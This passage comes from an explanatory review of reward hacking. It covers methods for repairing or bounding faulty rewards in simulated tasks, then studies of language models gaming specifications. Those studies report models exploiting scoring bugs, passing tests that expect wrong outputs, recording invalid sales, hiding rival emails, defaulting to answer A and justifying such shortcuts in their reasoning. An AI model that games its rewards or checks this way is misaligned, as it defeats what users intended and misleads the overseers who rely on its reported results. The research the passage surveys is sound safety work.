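In the example above, for a policy that hovers half the time and has a proxy gain of 2.5, the new formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.59, compared with 0.55 under Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. Both lower bounds are positive exactly when g is larger than √(1 − r²) × √χ². For a known r, the new formula therefore doesn't prove that any additional policies are safe, but it gives each policy's exact worst case and can rank policies differently.

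Liu and colleagues compared their method with that of Laidlaw and colleagues in the same five tasks. The worst-case figures are in standard deviations, relative to the reference policy, and exclude states that this policy never visits. The diabetes returns are again in thousands.

| Task | True return, reference | True return, χ² penalty | True return, worst-case training | Worst case, χ² penalty | Worst case, worst-case training |
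|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Diabetes | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Worst-case training improved the worst case in all five tasks but gave a lower true return in three, because it also guards against rewards other than the true one. Some of these rewards are implausible, since a loss of five million standard deviations requires a reward that puts enormous penalties on states the reference policy hardly ever visits.

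Part of the improvement came from better estimates of how often each policy visits each state. When Liu and colleagues trained the estimating network more thoroughly but kept the original χ² penalty, the true return rose to −11.1 in the pandemic task and −48.3 in the diabetes task, almost the same as with worst-case training.

The method is sensitive to r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in each of four tasks, and the trained policy had a higher true return than the reference policy in only 13 of the 36 cases. In traffic, only r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 worked. They say they chose r by the best worst-case return, which doesn't require the true reward, and the policies trained with the chosen values all beat the reference policy. However, in the tomato world they chose 0.4 although their results show a better worst case for 0.2. This may be because the policy trained with 0.2 entered cells unknown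 to the reference policy much more often.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known terms with uncertain weights. This assumption fits most flight rewards. The designer can also see which weights would hurt the trained policy most. If nearly all the weight in the worst case falls on tilt, for example, the designer should check the tilt term first. In the pandemic task, this version had the best true return, −9.9. But it can't protect against a term that nobody has listed, such as motor heat.

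### Correcting the reward with comparisons

People who can compare episodes can help to correct the reward itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and add a learned correction:

new reward = proxy reward + correction

The correction is a neural network that starts at zero and gives a number for each step, based on the state, the action and the next state. The method repeats four steps:

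1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record episodes from this policy and from a reference policy.
3. Ask a person which episode in each pair is better.
4. Train the correction again on all the answers so far.

The third step compares a possible exploit with ordinary behaviour. In the earlier calculation for the delivery drone, for example, endless hovering earned about 2,000 points more than a quick landing, although a person would prefer the landing.

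A program could fit this answer by adding that many points to the landing or by subtracting them from the hover. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prefer subtraction, because reward hacking usually involves a reward that is too high somewhere. Besides using the usual comparison loss, they penalise any correction to the preferred episode. If the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, they penalise corrections to both episodes. These penalties shrink over time, so the program can eventually make other corrections.

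They tested the method in the traffic, pandemic, diabetes and tomato tasks, with three random seeds each. After two reward updates, it clearly beat every alternative in all the tasks except traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative, including the penalties for departing from the reference policy, in all four tasks. It also did better than the reference policy, and it needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

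Without the two extra penalties, training was less stable, and the corrected reward favoured bad actions simply because the reference policy had taken them in episodes that people preferred.

Unlike the χ² penalty, this method can work with a poor reference policy, because it uses the policy only for comparison. Even a randomly initialised reference policy gave results that matched or beat the alternatives. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the trained policy stops changing between updates, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof makes the strong assumptions that every relevant pair of episodes is compared and that there are no errors in judging how far each episode falls short of the best possible behaviour.

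In the experiments, a program made the comparisons using the true reward, with some random errors, because asking experts would have been too expensive. It compared whole episodes, which last 5,760 steps in the diabetes task. A human judge would have to watch long recordings and could make consistent mistakes, like the people who thought a robot's gripper was holding an object. The corrected reward can also fail later, as in the diabetes task, where training on it for longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse.

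### Using doubt about the reward

A designer who has no known exploit, reference policy or people to ask may still know the conditions for which the reward was written. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design, which uses this knowledge. Liu and colleagues describe the method as inferring the intended objective from the proxy reward and the context in which it was used for training.

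The program treats the written reward as evidence about the true reward. For each of many possible true rewards, it estimates how likely the designer would have been to write this reward if that were the true one. A possible true reward becomes more probable if the written reward leads to behaviour that scores well under it in the training conditions.

Suppose a designer writes a landing reward in a simulator that contains only grass and a pad, so the reward omits water. The true reward for crossing water might be −100, 0 or +100. In the simulator, the written reward (the proxy) leads to equally good behaviour in all three cases, so a program inferring the true reward from it keeps all three possibilities. The proxy would be a poor choice if the designer strongly disliked grass, so the program assigns that possibility a lower probability.

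The craft now has to fly to a pad behind a lake, and a detour loses 5 points. If the three possibilities are equally likely, crossing the lake scores 0 on average, so an agent that maximises the average still crosses. A cautious agent considers the worst case, −100, and takes the detour. Doubt about the reward therefore changes the behaviour only if the agent also avoids risk.

This caution also makes the craft avoid harmless things that were missing from the simulator, such as a painted road. The designer must also include water among the features that could matter, because a program that can't distinguish water from grass won't be cautious over water.

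#### Reducing rewards that estimates disagree on

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) uses several networks to estimate the return of each action and several annotators to rate its reward. The more the networks or the annotators disagree, the less the reward influences the agent.

In a simple made-up example, the program scores each action by subtracting the standard deviation of its value estimates from their average. An action with estimates averaging 10 and a standard deviation of 6 scores 4, while one with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 7. The agent picks the second action because its value is more certain.

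The best result Singha reports is 93.6 per cent fewer cases of reward hacking in gridworlds than with other methods. Singha also tested two simulated walking robots. The annotators were simulated.

The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where the estimates disagree most. This is plausible for unfamiliar states, but the reward for many exploits is not uncertain. The boat in CoastRunners hit the same three targets repeatedly, so networks trained on its experience could have predicted the points accurately. The people who misjudged the robot's gripper all made the same mistake. In both cases, the estimates could agree on a wrong reward. The method may also reduce the reward for behaviour the designer wants, such as an agent's first good landing, because that is unfamiliar too.

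### Stopping before the true return falls

Even with a faulty reward, early training often improves the true return. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains geometrically why the return can later fall. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.)

Any policy can be described as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time it spends taking each action in each state. Its return under a given reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so each reward defines a direction in which its return rises fastest. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true return.

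But the shares can't be negative or add up to more than 1, and the craft's motion limits them further. When training reaches one of these limits, it can only continue by changing direction to follow the limit. The new direction still raises the proxy return but may lower the true return.

In a simplified example, a craft spends a share x of its time descending gently, a share y descending fast, and the rest hovering, so x + y can't exceed 1. The true return is 2x + y, so gentle descent counts twice as much as fast descent. The proxy return is x + 2y, which reverses those weights. At the start of training, the craft only hovers.

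| Stage of training | x | y | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the limit | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

At first, the craft hovers less and descends more often, both fast and gently, and both the proxy return and the true return rise. Once it no longer hovers, it can make more fast descents only by making fewer gentle ones. The proxy return then keeps rising, but the true return falls.

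The stopping rule requires an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Training should stop as soon as its direction differs from the proxy's by more than 90 degrees minus this bound, because the true return might then fall. In the example, the rewards are about 37 degrees apart, so training has to stop when its direction differs from the proxy's by more than 53 degrees. This difference is zero until the craft reaches the limit and then jumps to about 72 degrees, so training stops with the true return at its peak of 1.33.

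In the experiments in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the rule always prevented a fall in the true return, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the environment. The rule has to stop whenever a fall is possible, even if the true return would have continued to rise. In the example, if the proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the limit would have left the return at 1.67 instead of 2.

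Finding the exact direction of training is also impractical except in very small worlds, because the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The experiments therefore used approximations. A flight simulator with continuous positions and speeds has far more states. A designer with a good success measure can skip the calculation and go back to the saved policy that scores best on that measure.

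## What results from simple tasks say about larger systems

After pretraining a language model to predict text, developers train it in much the same way as designers train a lander. They give it tasks, score its attempts with a program or a learned reward, and make the better attempts more likely. The language model is the policy, and its actions are pieces of text, some of which are commands to other programs. One method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same task, much as the worked example of a policy-gradient update compared three flights with their mean. Several faults found in simple simulated tasks have also appeared in language models trained this way.

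### The boat and the coin again

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned Leike and colleagues' gridworlds into text and let language models choose the moves. They told the models the grid and the possible actions, but not the goal. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off one arrow tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward alone. Models of every size learned to step back and forth. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden performance score near 0.

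Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, because the models found the back-and-forth trick at once and never tried a lap. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of only 24 for its laps, compared with a hidden score of 48. Training would therefore have done little to encourage laps even if a model had tried one, a fault Leike and colleagues built into this world.

In another gridworld, the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and stepping into water ends the episode. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water, apparently because they misidentified it as the goal. Ending the episode quickly in the water lost fewer points than a long search, just as a lander can score better by crashing immediately than by continuing to fly.

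A language model has also failed in a similar way to the agent that ran past its coin. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained language models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was right for every question, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. On 135 new questions with shuffled answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99 per cent of the time and got about 26 per cent right, as it would have by guessing. The same model trained on shuffled answers got about 67 per cent right.

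Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers stopped some of the models from defaulting to A on mathematics questions. But two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A for about 84 per cent of 50 questions on other subjects. Early goals also persisted in Brown and Young's mazes, although the later training there did nothing to discourage them.

### How often finished models game a specification

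In these experiments, researchers trained models on a known fault and looked for its effects. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) instead tested finished models in the form users get. They built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its developers or users would not want.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
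|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing a rating link less often with rude customers than with friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one about another product |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Programming, easy and hard (two settings) | Passing every test, although one test expects a wrong output |
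| Multiple choice, scoring revealed | Picking a wrong answer that will score highly |
| Multiple choice, two actions | Picking the misaligned action because it earns more reward |

Every leading model in the comparison gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Most of the models date from 2025, so this order may not hold for their successors.

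Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning raises the rate of gaming by comparing four pairs of models with public weights. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first one further to reason, using reinforcement learning alone or with other methods. The second model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent, so a rate of 10 per cent would become about 13 per cent at the low end and 27 per cent at the high end. The average increase was 301 per cent in the settings that involve code (programming and data entry) and 43 per cent in the others. The larger increase in code settings makes sense if the gaming comes from training, since the developers had trained all these models on mathematics and programming problems.

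Part of the increase may reflect skill, because some of the earlier models made too little progress in data entry to have a chance to cheat. The comparison also cannot show whether training had rewarded similar exploits or whether learning to reason makes gaming more likely by itself. Letting a model reason for longer had only a weak effect. All six models in that test gamed more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and the two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning.

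The rates also depend on wording. In the sales setting, the instructions call the quota the top priority and tell the model only to "avoid" large discounts. When stricter instructions forbade the invalid sales, the rate fell almost to zero. Many of the models may therefore have been exploiting a loosely worded rule rather than ignoring a clear one. In the programming settings, an explicit ban on the exploit lowered the rate much less.

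The scoring also adds a small upward bias. In the customer service setting, the score is the difference between two rates, and a negative difference counts as zero. Suppose a model leaves out the link in 10 per cent of conversations, whatever the customer is like. Its score should be zero, but with 100 conversations of each kind, chance alone would give it an average score of about 1.7 per cent.

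In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models longer tasks with files and programs, which could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 took a prohibited shortcut in 0.6 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same base model but learned mainly by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. That is a 23-fold difference, whereas Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found an increase of 56 per cent from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1. R1 and R1-Zero are different models, so the figures need not match. Both comparisons show an increase, but neither isolates the effect of reinforcement learning from other differences between the models.

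### The same optimisation with a stronger optimiser

The main argument that these results apply to larger systems is that training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, whether the policy is a small network or a language model. If this is right, training on faulty rewards should make exploitation more common in both. A stronger optimiser also tries more kinds of behaviour, so it should find more of the faults in a reward, as Pan and colleagues' more capable agents did.

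The increase in all four pairs of models fits this argument, and so does a case that Dharna and colleagues describe from the dungeon game NetHack. An agent had to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Its designers trained it with a reward model built from a language model's judgement of what looks like progress, and it succeeded in 40 per cent of games, which no earlier method had managed. However, it never left the first level. Instead, it killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make every monster keep changing its appearance. Often a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it. The designers suspect that the language model's guidance made the agent explore better, and so led it to a fault that earlier agents had missed.

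But greater capability doesn't always lead to more exploitation. Mishra and colleagues found that the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems even when the answer in training was always A. Of the 13 models Thaman tested, Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks and took no prohibited shortcuts on the standard versions.

Agents also seem more likely to exploit shortcuts when the honest solution is harder. When Thaman made the tasks harder but left the same shortcuts in place, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, although for Claude Opus 4.5 it reached only 1.2 per cent, and that increase was too small to be significant by itself. Osei's cleaning agent faced a similar choice, because it could cover dirt in one action but needed many to deliver it.

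### A model that can state the intention

Unlike a lander's policy network, which has no description of what the designer meant, a language model can often describe what the user wanted and recognise that an exploit violates it. If that knowledge controlled its actions, the model would rarely exploit a reward whose purpose it understood, and reminding it of that purpose would prevent most of the remaining cases.

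When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting, the rate of gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. This remedy is new, since such an instruction would not affect a lander. It did not eliminate the gaming, though, and it requires the designer to know the exploit in advance.

Çağatan and Zhao also tried telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 of the model that sailed laps without being told. Before the instruction, Qwen's observed reward was −20, so it was not collecting much reward either, although they call that behaviour a clear exploit. The instruction may mostly have clarified the task.

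Awareness of what users intend evidently does not ensure that a model acts on it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code, although they showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed such strategies when asked. Mishra and colleagues measured a similar mismatch in Qwen2.5-3B after training it on questions whose correct answer was always option A. Another language model judged that, in 66 per cent of the test questions, Qwen's reasoning supported the correct answer but Qwen then selected a wrong option. A simpler check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, gave only 19 per cent. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but by both measures the mismatch was much rarer after training on shuffled answers.

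Understanding the task could even make exploitation worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that large models pose a new kind of risk because they can reason about how they are evaluated. In Thaman's tests, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72 per cent of their exploits, often describing the shortcut as a sensible way to save time.

If a designer removes the reward for hovering, a lander has to find its next exploit by trial and error, but a language model may have learned something more general. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that when researchers blocked some exploits, models switched to others that still earned reward. Before the models began to exploit the proxy regularly, they also got better at predicting what it would reward. Tests of this and related abilities identified models that still rarely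 exploited the reward but would do so often later in training.

### Goals from before the first reward

The network that controls a simulated lander usually starts with random parameters, but a language model has already acquired habits, and perhaps goals, from pretraining before it receives any reward. The same faulty reward should therefore have different effects on different models.

An experiment in *Countdown-Code* (2026) supports this. The researchers trained eight models by reinforcement learning on an exploitable reward, and only two learned the exploit. They then repeated the training with models that had not learned it, but first had them imitate about 15,600 examples, 1.2 per cent of which (fewer than 200) showed the exploit. Most of these models began exploiting the reward within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two ended with exploit rates above 96 per cent. Llama 3.1-8B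 still almost never used the exploit.

Knowing only the reward and the learning method would not have been enough to predict these results. Brown and Young write that comparatively little is known, even for simple agents, about how a sequence of reinforcement learning stages shapes behaviour in new conditions.

### Which claims a simple task can support

A single example from a simple task can refute a general claim. The agent that ran past its coin showed that a correct reward and skilful behaviour do not guarantee the intended goal, and this holds however much language models differ from that agent. It did not show that any language model would fail in this way. That took an experiment such as the one by Mishra and colleagues.

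Simple tasks are most useful for explaining how a failure happens. In the boat race, anyone can add up the rewards and see that a loop earns about as much as a lap. Researchers who study commercial language models usually can't see the rewards or the attempts used in training, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not establish which features of training had raised the rates they measured.

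The direction of an effect in a simple task is less certain to carry over to a larger system. Training on a faulty proxy increased exploitation in small worlds and, as far as one can judge from the paired models, in language models. More capable agents often exploited more in Pan and colleagues' simulations, but this pattern did not hold among the Qwen2.5 models. A direction found in a simple task is therefore best treated as a prediction to test in the larger system.

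Some of these tests have not been done. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave open whether exploitation grows smoothly during training or in sudden jumps like those Pan and colleagues saw. Çağatan and Zhao did not test whether their results hold for agents that write code or use other tools. Laidlaw and colleagues tried their remedy, a penalty for unfamiliar states, on one language model, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested theirs, regret-based training, only in gridworlds.

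A simple task cannot show how often a deployed system will exploit its reward. Even tests on language models give different rates, and the rate can change greatly when only the model's environment changes. Thaman reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent by restricting access to files and checking the work more strictly, while the models completed almost as many tasks. After deployment, the rate also depends on which tasks people set and which shortcuts those tasks contain. Tests can miss these conditions, just as simulated flights missed the heat in real quadrotors' motors.

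*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reaches a similar judgement about two earlier studies of reward hacking in language models. It finds a consistent but weak positive signal, and says that neither study establishes how readily the behaviour would arise in realistic use without the special training or prompts that produced it. To estimate how often a particular system behaves this way, a developer would have to sample the tasks it receives in use and check the results with a success measure that was not used in training.
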